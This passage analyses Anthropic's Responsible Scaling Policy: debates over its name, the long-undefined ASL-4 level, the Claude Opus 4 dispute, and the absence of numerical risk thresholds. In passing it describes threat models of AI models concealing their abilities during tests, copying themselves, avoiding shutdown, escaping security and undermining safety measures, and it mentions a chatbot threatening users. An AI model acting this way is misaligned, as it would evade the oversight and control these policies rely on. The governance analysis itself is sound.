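Campos wanted a name that left the result of the tests open and made it unmistakable that the measures weren't meant to be sufficient or to serve as a basis for regulation. The word "voluntary" conveys much of this. The rest of his proposed name is so general that it would also fit the promises Anthropic and other companies had made at the White House in July 2023, which had no levels or triggers. Campos seems to have recognised that a name couldn't convey everything, since he also wanted each policy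 to open with a disclaimer that its authors couldn't show it was enough to manage catastrophic risks.

Payor's name is the bluntest description of what the companies are doing. It would alert an official to the goal of building AGI, which Anthropic's title doesn't mention. But a company with no safety measures could also have an AGI scaling policy.

Mowshowitz chose his wording because he thought no company had shown anything close to a responsible policy on which models it would train. He thought Anthropic did have something approaching a responsible policy for giving people access to a model, assuming it was safe for the model to exist at all. The name he proposed therefore credits Anthropic only for its access policy, but it leaves out the containment measures. He said he would also accept "Scaling Policies", "AGI Scaling Policies" or Habryka's term.

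The simplest option, also raised in the dialogue, was to drop the word "responsible". Companies would publish "scaling policies", and ARC Evals would offer advice on which of them were responsible. An official would learn less from this name than from the others, but companies would no longer be calling their own policies responsible.

### OpenAI's reason, and the names that lasted

OpenAI had already chosen a different name before Habryka and Greenblatt published their dialogue. In its October 2023 announcement, *Frontier risk and preparedness*, the company said it would write a Risk-Informed Development Policy covering tests, protective actions and oversight. In its statement for the UK summit, it said it did not use Anthropic's term because capabilities can rise dramatically even when scale barely changes, for example through better algorithms.

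OpenAI's stated objection was to the word "scaling", and it gave no opinion on "responsible". The objection is fair if scale means size, as it often does in machine learning, but it is weaker against Anthropic's policy, which already defined scaling to include algorithmic improvements.

The replacement name lasted less than two months, until OpenAI published a beta version of the document as its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023. OpenAI (2023) also put the new name into its summit statement, keeping the old explanation and adding that the framework applied wherever new capabilities came from. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, was glad that OpenAI hadn't used Anthropic's name, which he said "many including myself objected to as inaccurate".

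The UK government instead called the first of its nine areas "responsible capability scaling", which removes the ambiguity that bothered OpenAI but keeps the word "responsible", Campos's objection. By the Seoul summit in May 2024, the language had moved closer to his suggestion, though still without mentioning a pause. OpenAI and other companies signed up to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the summit, and Google DeepMind called its 2024 policy the Frontier Safety Framework.

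"Responsible scaling policy" has lasted as a term for the general idea, even at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document on how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union, acknowledges METR's proposal for Responsible Scaling Policies as an influence. OpenAI's own approach is still based on its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic has kept the name through every version of its policy.

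## ASL-4, the level left undefined

Version 1.0 describes dangerous capabilities and safeguards in detail only up to ASL-3. For ASL-4, the policy's summary table contains only Anthropic's promise to define the capabilities, and the tests for them, before training ASL-3 models. Several reviewers thought the policy's most important decisions belonged in that row.

### What Anthropic promised, and by when

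Anthropic promised several times, in slightly different words, to define ASL-4. The loosest version is a commitment "to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". The most exact version is among the ASL-3 containment measures. Once a model had triggered the ASL-3 tests, Anthropic would not continue training it until the company had defined ASL-4 capabilities and written "warning sign" tests to show when a model was approaching them. The same rule applied to higher levels, so Anthropic would also need tests for ASL-5 before it trained an ASL-4 model.

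The exact wording required Anthropic to say, by ASL-3, what would make a model ASL-4 and how it would detect one. Anthropic could put off deciding on safeguards until a model came close to ASL-4, when training would have to pause until the containment measures were ready. Someone who had read only the loose wording could reasonably think Anthropic had promised the safeguards by ASL-3 too, and people argued about this in 2025.

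Anthropic needed to describe ASL-4 before training ASL-3 models so that it could watch for signs of ASL-4 during that training. It expected tests for ASL-4 to be hard to write, partly because a model might conceal its abilities and partly because it is difficult to predict what a large collection of models could do together.

### Anthropic's early guess

Near the end of the policy, Anthropic published a guess at what ASL-4 would involve, so that it could begin preparing. A model might qualify through misuse if AI had become the biggest national security threat in a major field, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. In that case, security professionals discussing cybersecurity would mostly mean attacks that used AI. Anthropic suggested that a related criterion could be whether releasing the model without safeguards might cause millions of deaths, compared with the threshold of thousands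 in its general definition of a catastrophe.

A model might also qualify as ASL-4 if it could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely in the real world, although people could still stop it with a focused effort. By contrast, Anthropic thought an ASL-3 model would probably fail to get past even simple security.

Under the remaining criterion, AI research, a model would qualify if its weights would be a "massive boost" to a malicious AI development programme, for example by making the programme much more likely to produce a model that met the other criteria. Anthropic summed up an ASL-4 model as better than the best humans in some worrying areas but not all. It thought that models that could withstand concerted human resistance over the long term, or fully automate scientific research, might belong at a higher level.

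Anthropic sketched the safeguards ASL-4 would require. Stealing the weights, which had to be expensive for a state at ASL-3, would have to be prohibitively expensive, even with help from a significant number of employees and the model itself. Anthropic would also need an "affirmative case" that its models would not try to undermine its safety measures or cause a catastrophe on their own. Automated monitoring would cover all use inside and outside the company, and an alarm would start a shutdown. External auditors would check these measures because a failure could harm so many people outside Anthropic.

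Anthropic expected ASL-4 security alone to require new research and "multiple years of advance planning". But it thought the ASL-3 requirements might start to apply within a year or two, and it gave no estimate of how soon ASL-4 might follow. If ASL-4 came soon after ASL-3, a company that waited for a definition before starting the security work would face a long pause.

Anthropic went no further because it thought definitions of all the future levels "would almost certainly not stand the test of time". It expected practical experience with ASL-2 and ASL-3 models to change them, and warned that its guesses would probably bear little resemblance to the final version. It argued that the scheme would still provide guardrails for the next model. This is true only if Anthropic finishes each definition on time, and the critics weren't sure it would.

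### An IOU on the most important questions

In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, Greenblatt and Habryka both called the undefined ASL-4 an IOU. Greenblatt thought the policy was basically an IOU "on the most important questions", and that this was "probably ok-ish". Anthropic had written rules for ASL-3, but that level didn't worry him much. He understood it as one where people might misuse a model but the model probably wasn't dangerous by itself. He expected an ASL-4 model to be seriously capable of replicating on its own and perhaps escaping.

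Habryka thought Anthropic had left an IOU in place of its most crucial decisions because people seemed to be treating scaling policies as binding, rather than as descriptions of what a company expected to do. If a company couldn't publish a policy and later change its mind, he expected it to avoid committing to anything real. Greenblatt thought it was mostly good that companies would face consequences for weakening a policy, and he was fine with one document containing both firm rules and tentative guesses.

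Mowshowitz also called the missing ASL-4 definition an IOU in December. He noted that if Anthropic had not written it by the time it was needed, the policy's own procedure would require the company to stop training until it did. That gives Anthropic a strong reason to write the definition if it wants to keep training. But its board could also amend the policy to remove the obligation.

Mowshowitz proposed that a company should always state a hard upper bound for the level two above its current one. Anthropic was at ASL-2, so it would have had to immediately publish a list of signs that a model might be ASL-4, and treat any approach to them as a reason for alarm. He didn't expect the list to be the final definition. This is a good answer to Anthropic's worry about definitions that don't last, since a rough bound can be wrong in its details and still identify a model that is far too dangerous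 for its safeguards.

He thought Anthropic's guess was much better than no guess, but he found the misuse criterion odd because it compares AI with other threats. If ordinary cyberattacks doubled, for example, a model could become considerably more dangerous without AI becoming the main source of risk. He also asked what level of persuasive ability should count. He worried more about speed. He expected only a narrow window in which a model could replicate indefinitely and people could still stop it, so the time between ASL-4 and ASL-5 might be much less than a year. If Anthropic defined each level only on reaching the one below, it would then have almost no time to prepare.

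Christiano took a middle position. He counted the early guidance on ASL-4 among the policy's strengths, but thought more clarity would be a major improvement because people could then examine and debate the conditions. Where Anthropic couldn't be clearer yet, he wanted it to say more about how it would decide whether a given set of tests, security and safety measures was adequate. Anthropic could have done this in 2023, because deciding who reviews the evidence and who can reject it doesn't require knowing what an ASL-4 model will look like.

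### Success at ASL-3 as a source of false confidence

Vaniver worried that the policy might get Anthropic safely to ASL-3 and then be no use at the next step, after its early success had wrongly convinced people that it worked. The approach depends on Anthropic foreseeing how to test for and secure against each new danger, or having the wisdom to stop when it can't. Doing this once would be weak evidence that Anthropic could do it again with models capable enough to disempower humanity.

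The policy's own account of the two levels supports him. At ASL-3, containment mainly means keeping human thieves away from a model that can't do much to escape. At ASL-4, Anthropic has to assume that the model may help the thieves or try to undermine the safety measures itself. Securing an ASL-3 model is therefore little evidence that Anthropic could contain an ASL-4 model.

A commenter who disagreed with most of Vaniver's review partly conceded this point, replying "maybe" and saying they weren't aware of a better plan. Vaniver was moderately optimistic about simply stopping. If a pause is meant to buy time for safety research, he wasn't convinced that researchers would get much more out of a model just below ASL-3 than out of the ASL-2 models they already had.

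### The 60% forecast

Greenblatt asked how likely Anthropic was to flesh out the ASL-4 tests and safeguards before a model triggered ASL-3, or within two years if no model did. In the dialogue, he put the chance at "maybe 60%" for the two-year version, which would require Anthropic to produce ASL-4 tests and some ASL-4 safeguards that struck him as specific. Habryka roughly agreed with the number.

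They differed more over the other 40%. Habryka thought that outcome would be really bad, because the policy would have persuaded leaders in AI safety to support Anthropic, and got many people "off of Anthropic's back", without its most important part ever appearing. He also expected objecting to become harder. He said that most people working in AI safety already worked for companies trying to build AGI, and he feared that by the time the IOU came due, too many careers and reputations would depend on good relations with those companies.

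Greenblatt suggested withholding full endorsement and pressing Anthropic until the ASL-4 commitments were more complete. Habryka replied that he could withhold his own endorsement, but that influence would then shift to people who gave theirs. Greenblatt was less pessimistic. He expected the Long-Term Benefit Trust, ARC Evals and some of Anthropic's own staff to hold the company to account, and he thought the risk that promises like these would never be kept was considerably higher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

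### What Anthropic defined, and when

Anthropic partly defined ASL-4 over the next two and a half years, then stopped using levels to plan for future models.

| Version | Capabilities calling for ASL-4 | ASL-4 safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Three guesses, with a definition promised before ASL-3 training | A sketch |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Still to come | Not specified |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Substantial help to state weapons programmes; dramatic acceleration of AI progress | Security against theft by states; most details left to a later update |
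| 2.2, May 2025 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 3.0, February 2026 | ASL-4 no longer used; new thresholds for the whole industry | No list of controls; developers should argue that the risk is contained |

An ASL had been a label for both models and safeguards, but in version 2.0 Anthropic redefined it as a set of safeguards only. Separate "Capability Thresholds" determined which set a model needed. Thirteen months after version 1.0, the policy still had no thresholds for ASL-4. Anthropic wrote that it was working on them and would check any model past the ASL-3 thresholds against the "forthcoming" ones before deploying it.

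Some of the 2023 thinking had already changed. AI research had its own threshold, which required at least ASL-3 security. Anthropic had decided that the abilities in its original autonomy tests didn't call for ASL-3 safeguards after all, and had made them a checkpoint that would prompt more testing. It acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous, a risk Mowshowitz had asked about, but thought it didn't understand the subject well enough to make commitments. It also stopped writing tests into the policy for the board to approve in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often, so the ASL-4 warning-sign tests it had promised no longer had an obvious place in the document.

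Version 2.1, which took effect on 31 March 2025, added the missing thresholds. Anthropic expected one of them, CBRN-4 (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), to require ASL-4 safeguards. A model would cross it by substantially helping a moderately resourced state programme to develop such weapons, for instance by designing new ones. The other, AI R&D-5, was for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Version 2.0 had described this as two years of progress at the recent average rate within a single year, or roughly a thousandfold increase in effective compute. The names are confusing because the lower AI R&D-4 threshold required only ASL-3 security, along with a written case about the risks from models with misaligned goals.

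The misuse criterion was narrower and easier to assess than in the 2023 guess, and the research criterion remained in a different form. Neither replication in the real world nor cyber operations had a threshold. Anthropic listed cyber operations only as a capability it would keep assessing, although it had given cyberattacks as one of two examples of areas where AI might become the main national security risk.

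Anthropic had still not defined most of the safeguards. It wrote that ASL-4 security would protect the model weights against theft by state-level attackers, and that it planned to explain the other CBRN-4 requirements in "a future update".

In the same version, Anthropic dropped the rule behind its original promise, which was to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. According to the changelog, reprinted in version 3.0, capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so the rule would add needless complexity. Anthropic promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. On its website, it described the new commitment without mentioning the old one.

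### The dispute over Claude Opus 4

Less than eight weeks later, on 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, the first time it had used them. The same day, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that Anthropic had released an ASL-3 model without defining ASL-4, and so might have abandoned one of its earliest promises. He disclosed funding from the Omidyar Network, which had also invested in Anthropic.

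An Anthropic spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. This was a poor defence, because Anthropic was still promising ASL-4 thresholds in that revision. After publication, the company made the better argument that its current policy did define the thresholds. Obsolete updated the article but maintained that the 2023 promise had also covered warning-sign tests, which were not in the policy.

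Both sides had a point. Anthropic had defined ASL-4 capabilities before it released the model, and had never promised to specify the ASL-4 safeguards by then. It also tested Opus 4 against the higher thresholds and reported the results in its *System Card* (2025) for the new models. But it had originally promised to define the tests before training continued past the ASL-3 trigger, and a document published with the finished model did not fulfill that promise. Because the deadline was a point in training, the thresholds published in March may also have come too late.

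Anthropic had amended the promise through its official process, so it didn't break the policy then in force. Lovely's complaint that it did so quietly was partly fair. The change was in the changelog, but readers who relied on the website's summary would have missed it.

A forum commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* raised another possible defence. Anthropic had called the ASL-3 safeguards precautionary and said it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 had "definitively passed" the threshold, so the commenter wondered whether Anthropic hadn't technically broken its promise. This defence is weak because, in version 1.0, the duty to define ASL-4 began when a model triggered the tests, which Anthropic had deliberately set to trigger early. Version 2.2 also required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show otherwise.

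The same uncertainty affects Greenblatt's forecast. His two years ended on 29 October 2025, and Anthropic had activated the ASL-3 safeguards in the nineteenth month. On the natural reading, his condition failed and the 60% never applied. If only a confirmed ASL-3 model counts, the condition may have held, but then the forecast was wrong about the safeguards. Version 2.2, still in force that October, named the attackers that ASL-4 security should stop but not the measures that would stop them. His simpler question was whether Anthropic would flesh out both the tests and the safeguards before ASL-3. The answer to that is clearer, since Anthropic produced thresholds and some tests but left the safeguards unfinished.

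Habryka's bad outcome had therefore partly happened, though critics were still able to object in public when it did.

### The end of ASL-4

In version 3.0, Anthropic kept the term ASL for the safeguards on its existing models. It had found a specific list of controls "overly rigid" for future capabilities, and it preferred instead to say what kind of argument a developer should make about the risk from its models and which attackers the argument should cover.

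Parts of the old ASL-4 remain under other names. One threshold in version 3.0 concerns new chemical or biological weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic recommends that all developers whose models reach it have security roughly at the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic itself promised protections at least as strong as ASL-3. The industry recommendations don't bind Anthropic if it acts alone, and version 3.0 also ended its unilateral commitment to pause. The policy still has no threshold for cyberattacks.

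Anthropic was right that early definitions might not last. Its ASL-3 autonomy trigger, the most concrete part of version 1.0, lasted only thirteen months. But its rough sketch of ASL-4 safeguards has held up better than Anthropic predicted. Security against states, outside review and a positive argument for safety all reappear in version 3.0, although Anthropic requires outside review only in some cases. This suggests that Anthropic could have published the kind of provisional bound Mowshowitz wanted in 2023 and revised it later.

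Vaniver's warning has also held up fairly well. Anthropic had its ASL-3 safeguards ready in time and activated them before it was certain they were needed. But on 10 February 2026, it announced that although Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, it stopped listing controls in advance for future capabilities. Vaniver had feared that early success would hide this kind of problem, but Anthropic reported it openly.

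## Vague wording and the missing risk thresholds

Anthropic described ASL-3 in much more detail than ASL-4, but many of the ASL-3 rules depend on words such as "unlikely" and "substantially", which version 1.0 doesn't define. Two people could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether Anthropic had met its commitments. Some reviewers wanted tighter wording, while Campos wanted a more basic addition, a risk threshold, which states the maximum acceptable probability of a harm of a given size. Version 1.0 gave the size of harm in its definition of a catastrophe, but it didn't set a maximum probability.

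### The loose phrases

| Phrase in version 1.0 | What depends on it | What a reader can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model would "substantially increase" the risk of misuse | Whether the model is ASL-3 under the misuse criterion | How large an increase counts |
| Non-state attackers are "unlikely" to be able to steal the weights | Whether Anthropic may continue training an ASL-3 model | What chance of theft is tolerable |
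| States can't steal the weights without "significant expense" | The same decision about training | How much a state would have to spend |
| Expert attackers can't get help that "significantly enables" catastrophic misuse | Whether Anthropic may deploy an ASL-3 model | How much help is too much |
| An ASL-3 model is "unlikely" to persist in the world or defeat simple security | Whether containment must guard against the model itself | How likely an escape is |

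The phrase "substantially increase" matters most, because a model that doesn't meet the autonomy criterion needs no ASL-3 safeguards until someone decides that the phrase describes it. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compared the policy with UK government guidance. It argued that nobody could verify this threshold, since experts could easily disagree about what it meant. It added that a significant increase in the risk of cyberattacks might look nothing like one in the risk of biological attacks.

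Mowshowitz thought the security goal was far better than nothing, but that a state might well consider stealing a model worth the "significant expense". A government whose only alternative was to train such a model itself should be willing to spend up to the cost of training on stealing one. If Anthropic couldn't protect its weights against a determined state such as North Korea or Russia, he wanted it to say so. Campos thought the ASL-3 measures left a significant chance that Russia or China would steal the model, and wrote that he knew of no supporter of scaling policies who denied it. Anthropic wrote that an ASL-3 model in the hands of a malicious or careless actor would carry "a significant risk of catastrophe via weaponized misuse". The overall danger therefore depends on the chance of theft multiplied by the chance that a stolen model leads to catastrophe, and neither is defined.

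One forum writer, rereading the policy in what they called "hairsplitting mode", criticized the rule that experts attacking the model must fail to get information of a certain sophistication, accuracy, usefulness, detail and frequency. The writer thought nobody could ever enforce the rule, because it left those five qualities undefined and also used the word "significantly". Anthropic did suggest measuring the help a model gives by comparing how well people succeed with and without it. But it said only that the testing "may" include such experiments, and it set no pass mark.

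The same writer objected to Anthropic's promise to fix newly discovered weaknesses promptly, for example within "50% of the time in which catastrophic harm could realistically occur". The fraction is exact, but the deadline depends on someone's guess about how long an attacker would need to turn a new weakness into a catastrophe. If the guess were ten days, Anthropic would have five days to fix the weakness.

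More exact wording wouldn't necessarily have produced a risk threshold. The autonomy trigger has a list of tasks, a number of attempts and a pass mark, but Anderson-Samways and colleagues still found it hard to say how much danger a model that met it would pose to society.

### How unlikely is "unlikely"?

Anthropic wrote that an ASL-3 model does not itself pose a threat of escaping through self-copying, because it is unlikely to be able to survive on its own in the outside world or get past even basic security protecting its weights. The ASL-3 containment measures are therefore aimed mainly at human thieves.

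Campos argued that it makes a huge difference whether "unlikely" means 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. He didn't think Anthropic's staff could demonstrate a probability below 1 in 1,000, and he found the other two figures alarmingly high.

A model would have to both defeat the security and persist to escape and spread, so the table below shows the joint probability for each of Campos's three meanings. The numbers are only illustrative because Anthropic never gave any. The last column uses an assumed 80% chance that a model able to defeat the security could also persist.

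| Meaning of each "unlikely" | Joint probability if independent | Joint probability if strongly correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 8 in 100 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 8 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 8 in 10,000 |

The correlated figures are probably more realistic, because breaking through security and surviving afterwards both take computer skills and the ability to work through long tasks without help. If Anthropic had underestimated a model's ability to do one, it would probably have underestimated the other too. Assuming correlation also matters more as "unlikely" gets stricter, raising the joint probability eightfold in the top row and 800-fold in the bottom row.

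Anthropic's sentence is consistent with every figure in the table, from one in a million to 8 in 100. Campos treated "unlikely" as a single probability and so overlooked that the model has to clear two obstacles. The second obstacle helps Anthropic's case a great deal if the two are independent, but hardly at all if they aren't.

These figures are not probabilities of a catastrophe, because people might find and stop an escaped model before it did much harm. But they apply to a single model, and Anthropic expected to train many.

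### Campos's argument from risk management

Campos objected to more than the vague adverbs. He had spent several months studying safety standards in dangerous industries, especially nuclear power, and he thought the policy did things in the wrong order. In his view, managing a risk means showing that it is below an acceptable level, so a company that doesn't know how large a risk is has not managed it, even if nothing has gone wrong so far.

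He described the standard process in six steps:

1. The company decides how much risk it will accept, in terms of both likelihood and severity. One of Campos's examples is a 0.1% chance of killing more than 1% of humanity.
2. It searches systematically for everything that could go wrong.
3. It estimates how likely and how severe each risk is, and compares the results with the limit it set at the start.
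4. It changes the system or adds safeguards until the risks are within that limit.
5. It monitors the system, in case the estimates were wrong or it missed something.
6. It reports the risks to the people who bear them.

Anthropic began with tests of dangerous capabilities, which Campos would put at step 5. He thought these tests were valuable for tracking a risk a company had already identified and estimated, but that they couldn't replace the estimate.

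Campos's best example comes from ARC Evals' description of scaling policies, which suggested a limit for models that could guide people through making a bioweapon. A model would reach the limit if most people with any life sciences degree could use it to do about as well as specialists with PhDs do without AI. He asked why it should be most people, and whether it would be fine if only 10% of them could do this. Answering these questions requires first deciding what chance of a biological attack is acceptable.

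He also thought a threshold would make it easier to hold a company to account. If a company calls an accident unlikely and it happens anyway, outsiders can't tell whether the company managed the risk badly or was unlucky. A number only partly solves this, because an event with a 1% probability can happen even if the company estimated it correctly. Outsiders could compare many estimates with what happened over time, but they couldn't do this for extinction.

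Campos complained that step 2 gave Anthropic no process for finding risks it hadn't thought of. He pointed to Chernobyl, where the engineers hadn't believed such an accident was possible, and to Fukushima, where many things went wrong at once. He also thought scaling policies neglected dangers that arise when several capabilities combine. Anthropic partly conceded this in version 1.0, saying that it didn't expect its tests to be comprehensive and had concentrated on the sources of catastrophe it thought would probably arise first.

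These were two of the three failures he considered most serious. The other was the emergency clause, which he thought undid the commitments.

#### The comparison with ISO 31000

ISO 31000 is a general guideline on risk management from the International Organization for Standardization. Campos compared it with ARC Evals' outline of a scaling policy, using Anthropic's policy for examples.

| ARC Evals' outline | Nearest part of ISO 31000 | What Campos thought was missing |
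|---|---|---|
| Limits on capabilities, beyond which scaling would be unsafe | Criteria for how much risk, and what kind, the organisation may take | A scale of likelihood, and so any argument that a model within the limits is safe |
| Protective measures, and tests for early warning signs | Analysis of likelihoods, consequences and controls, then a comparison with the criteria | Estimates of the risk, and a systematic search for risks |
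| A pause if protective measures fall behind | A choice of responses, including not starting the activity at all | A way to tell when the protective measures are sufficient |
| Accountability and outside criticism | Monitoring, review and reporting | Reports to the people at risk before the company takes the risk |

Anthropic had promised to publish its test results after deployment where possible. Campos called this a good start, but the company would already have taken much of the risk by then.

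The comparison with ISO 31000 shows what Anthropic left out, but the standard isn't demanding. It lets each organisation choose its own criteria, so a company could set a very lax limit and still follow it. Campos wrote that most people working on EU standards considered ISO 31000 and its AI-specific adaptation weak, and that experts from other industries, such as medical devices, considered them extremely weak. He wanted AI companies to start from these standards and improve on them.

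He also allowed companies to express likelihood in words, provided the words referred to ranges, which could span orders of magnitude. Anthropic could therefore have answered part of his objection with a footnote defining "unlikely" as, say, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. This small change would have let readers judge whether they could accept the risk.

#### The comparison with nuclear power

Campos's other comparison, with nuclear power, was much more demanding. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reactor designs to have a theoretical rate of core damage of no more than once in 10,000 years. According to the figures he quoted, US utilities ask for once in 100,000 years, and the best plants in operation achieve about once in a million.

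He argued that engineers can support such figures because they know how a nuclear plant works and can fail, but that nobody understood large language models that well. As evidence, he pointed to smaller failures, such as Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatening users after months of testing, and to the fact that developers could not stop people from bypassing their models' safeguards.

### The estimates of 1% to 5%

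The forecasters and AI safety researchers Campos consulted thought an ASL-3 system might carry an annual extinction risk above 1%, and as high as 5%. These figures are 100 to 500 times the commission's limit for core damage, an accident that doesn't necessarily kill anyone.

The estimates are weak evidence of how large the risk is. Campos did not say how many people he asked or how he worded the question. He asked people "around me", who were probably more worried than most experts. He wrote that the estimates were "several times above 1%", which could mean either that several people gave answers above 1% or that the answers were several times higher than 1%.

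Respondents may also have had different systems in mind, since ASL-3 covers everything from a model that barely meets one of the criteria to one that falls just short of ASL-4. Campos didn't say whether the figures assumed that Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards were in place and working.

Events since then can't settle the matter. Anthropic began applying ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Even at a 5% annual risk, humanity had about a 93% chance of surviving the next eighteen months. Someone who started out thinking a 5% annual risk and no risk were equally likely would now give the 5% risk a probability of about 48%.

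Campos proposed a better study, in which an independent body would select a panel of forecasters, risk management experts and AI risk experts with no conflicts of interest. The panel would estimate the annual chance that China, Russia, North Korea, Saudi Arabia or Iran would steal an ASL-3 model, and the chances that a stolen model would leak, help someone build a biological weapon or enable large-scale cyberattacks. It would also consider accidents that happened before any ASL-4 test gave a warning. The panel would publish its methods, though Campos accepted that it might have to keep its theft estimates private.

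This would have been much more informative than his own survey, because a reader who disagreed with the total could have seen which estimate was responsible and replaced it. Anthropic was already planning to privately estimate, before each training run, what the model would be able to do, including how likely it was to reach the next ASL. But version 1.0 didn't require it to estimate the chance that such a model would cause a catastrophe.

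### Numerical thresholds for ASL-3 and ASL-4

In March 2024, Anderson-Samways and colleagues proposed numerical risk thresholds. They took the numbers from limits on "societal risk", which regulators in other industries use for accidents that kill many people at once. They looked at limits for events with at least 1,000 deaths, which roughly matched Anthropic's definition of a catastrophe.

The most permissive limit found was one such event in 10,000 years, which the UK's Health and Safety Executive set in 1991 and later made ten times stricter. The strictest was one in 10 billion years, which the Czech Republic applies to hazardous facilities. Regulators often set a second, "broadly acceptable" level about a hundred times lower than the maximum.

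The IAPS researchers suggested that companies choose an ASL-4 threshold within the range of maximum limits and set the ASL-3 threshold a hundred times lower. At the permissive end of that range, a model would be ASL-3 if its annual chance of causing a catastrophe exceeded one in a million, and ASL-4 if it exceeded one in 10,000. These figures apply to the risk before any safeguards, because the level determines which safeguards the model needs.

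They also wanted lower limits for larger disasters. If the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, a limit of once in 10,000 years for a disaster that kills 1,000 people becomes once in 10 million years for one that kills a million.

By these standards, Anthropic's early guess at ASL-4 was very permissive. Its misuse criterion was that AI would be the main threat in a major area, which the IAPS researchers took to mean that the risk from AI would have to equal the risk from everything else. They cited an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie that, without AI, the annual chance of a bioweapons disaster killing more than 1,000 people was above 1%. On this reading, a model would count as ASL-4 only if it added a risk about a hundred times higher than the most permissive limit in other industries.

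Mowshowitz also objected that a threshold of this kind moves when the other risks change. The IAPS researchers added that a less scrupulous company could choose whichever estimate of the existing risk suited it. They preferred an absolute limit, such as a 0.01% chance of a biological catastrophe that couldn't have happened without AI.

The two ends of their range, however, differ by a factor of a million, while Campos's three meanings of "unlikely" differ by a factor of only a hundred. The proposal wouldn't constrain a company much unless the company committed to a point in the range, and the researchers didn't say which point they favoured. They called their suggestions very tentative and thought a government or industry body should ultimately set the thresholds.

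### Could anyone have estimated the probabilities?

An obvious objection to both Campos and IAPS is that nobody could have estimated these probabilities credibly. Observation alone could never confirm them, because being 95% confident that a catastrophe happens less than once in a million years would require observing about three million years without one. Any figure would have to come from modelling and expert judgement. Anderson-Samways and colleagues admitted that very low probabilities are hard to measure and that some risks might not allow even a subjective estimate, so they suggested using qualitative thresholds alongside the numbers.

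Campos answered that the nuclear industry had faced the same problem. In the 1970s it had had too few accidents to show the true failure rate, so people could believe what they liked about it. The industry developed methods for estimating the risk anyway. This precedent is encouraging, but Campos had also explained that reactors are an easier case because their engineers know how they work.

Anthropic's later experience supports the sceptics. Version 1.0 set a sixfold safety buffer between the point that triggers a test and the point of real danger. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, because its techniques couldn't give confident predictions, and that it had relied on observation and rough forecasts. Predicting how much more training a model needs before it becomes dangerous should be easier than predicting how often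 it will kill thousands of people. If Anthropic couldn't make the easier prediction, a risk figure such as one in a million would have been close to meaningless.

A cruder estimate might still have been worth publishing. Experts who can't distinguish a risk of 1 in a million from 1 in 10 million may be able to say whether they mean 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000, and critics could then have challenged their reasons.

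Campos could also accept that the numbers were impossible to estimate and keep his conclusion. By his standard, a company that can't estimate a risk hasn't shown that it is acceptable, and so shouldn't impose it on other people. Anthropic's default was to continue unless a test gave it a reason to stop. Better forecasting wouldn't resolve this disagreement about the burden of proof.

Defenders of the policy also replied that a rough public policy can be improved. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano argued that even preliminary policies like Anthropic's reduced risk. A commenter on Campos's post was frustrated that most of it argued that existing scaling policies were insufficient, which the commenter already accepted. The commenter thought the important question was whether adopting such policies now would make it easier to get better rules later.

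Campos had anticipated the argument that the policy was only a first version. He asked for an example of any industry that had raised its standards that way within five years. Aviation had done it over decades, after many crashes. If supporters were counting on accidents to drive the improvement, or on having plenty of time, he thought they should say so.

### What later versions changed

Anthropic revised the policy eight times in less than three years, but no version has included a numerical risk threshold. Anthropic lists the changes in version 3.4, which was still current on its website in December 2026.

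Some revisions removed numbers. In version 2.0, Anthropic replaced the sixfold safety buffer and the rule about extra work costing up to 1% of training with more general requirements. In version 2.2, it described its safeguards as "intended to mitigate risk to acceptable levels", without giving a figure for acceptable risk. By version 3.4, it had dropped the figures for deaths and damage from its definition of catastrophic risk. The term now refers generally to the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems.

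Anthropic later made some of its capability thresholds more exact. Under version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons if it could substitute for one of the few hundred or so leading specialists that a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. One way models can cross the AI research threshold is by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. These criteria are much easier to argue about than "substantially increase", and they separate the types of risk that IAPS wanted separated. But they still describe capabilities and don't specify how much risk is acceptable.

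The old wording also remains in Anthropic's recommendations for the industry. GovAI explained that, under these recommendations, developers whose models reach certain thresholds should make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. Anthropic acknowledged that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and thought third parties should ultimately decide which arguments were adequate.

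Anthropic has come closest to what Campos wanted with its regular risk reports, which it said in February 2026 would "quantify risk" across its deployed models. These reports must assess the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it, which covers several of the steps he found missing. But the main conclusions are still in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes the expected harm from known misalignment as "low" and some hidden forms of misalignment as "very unlikely".

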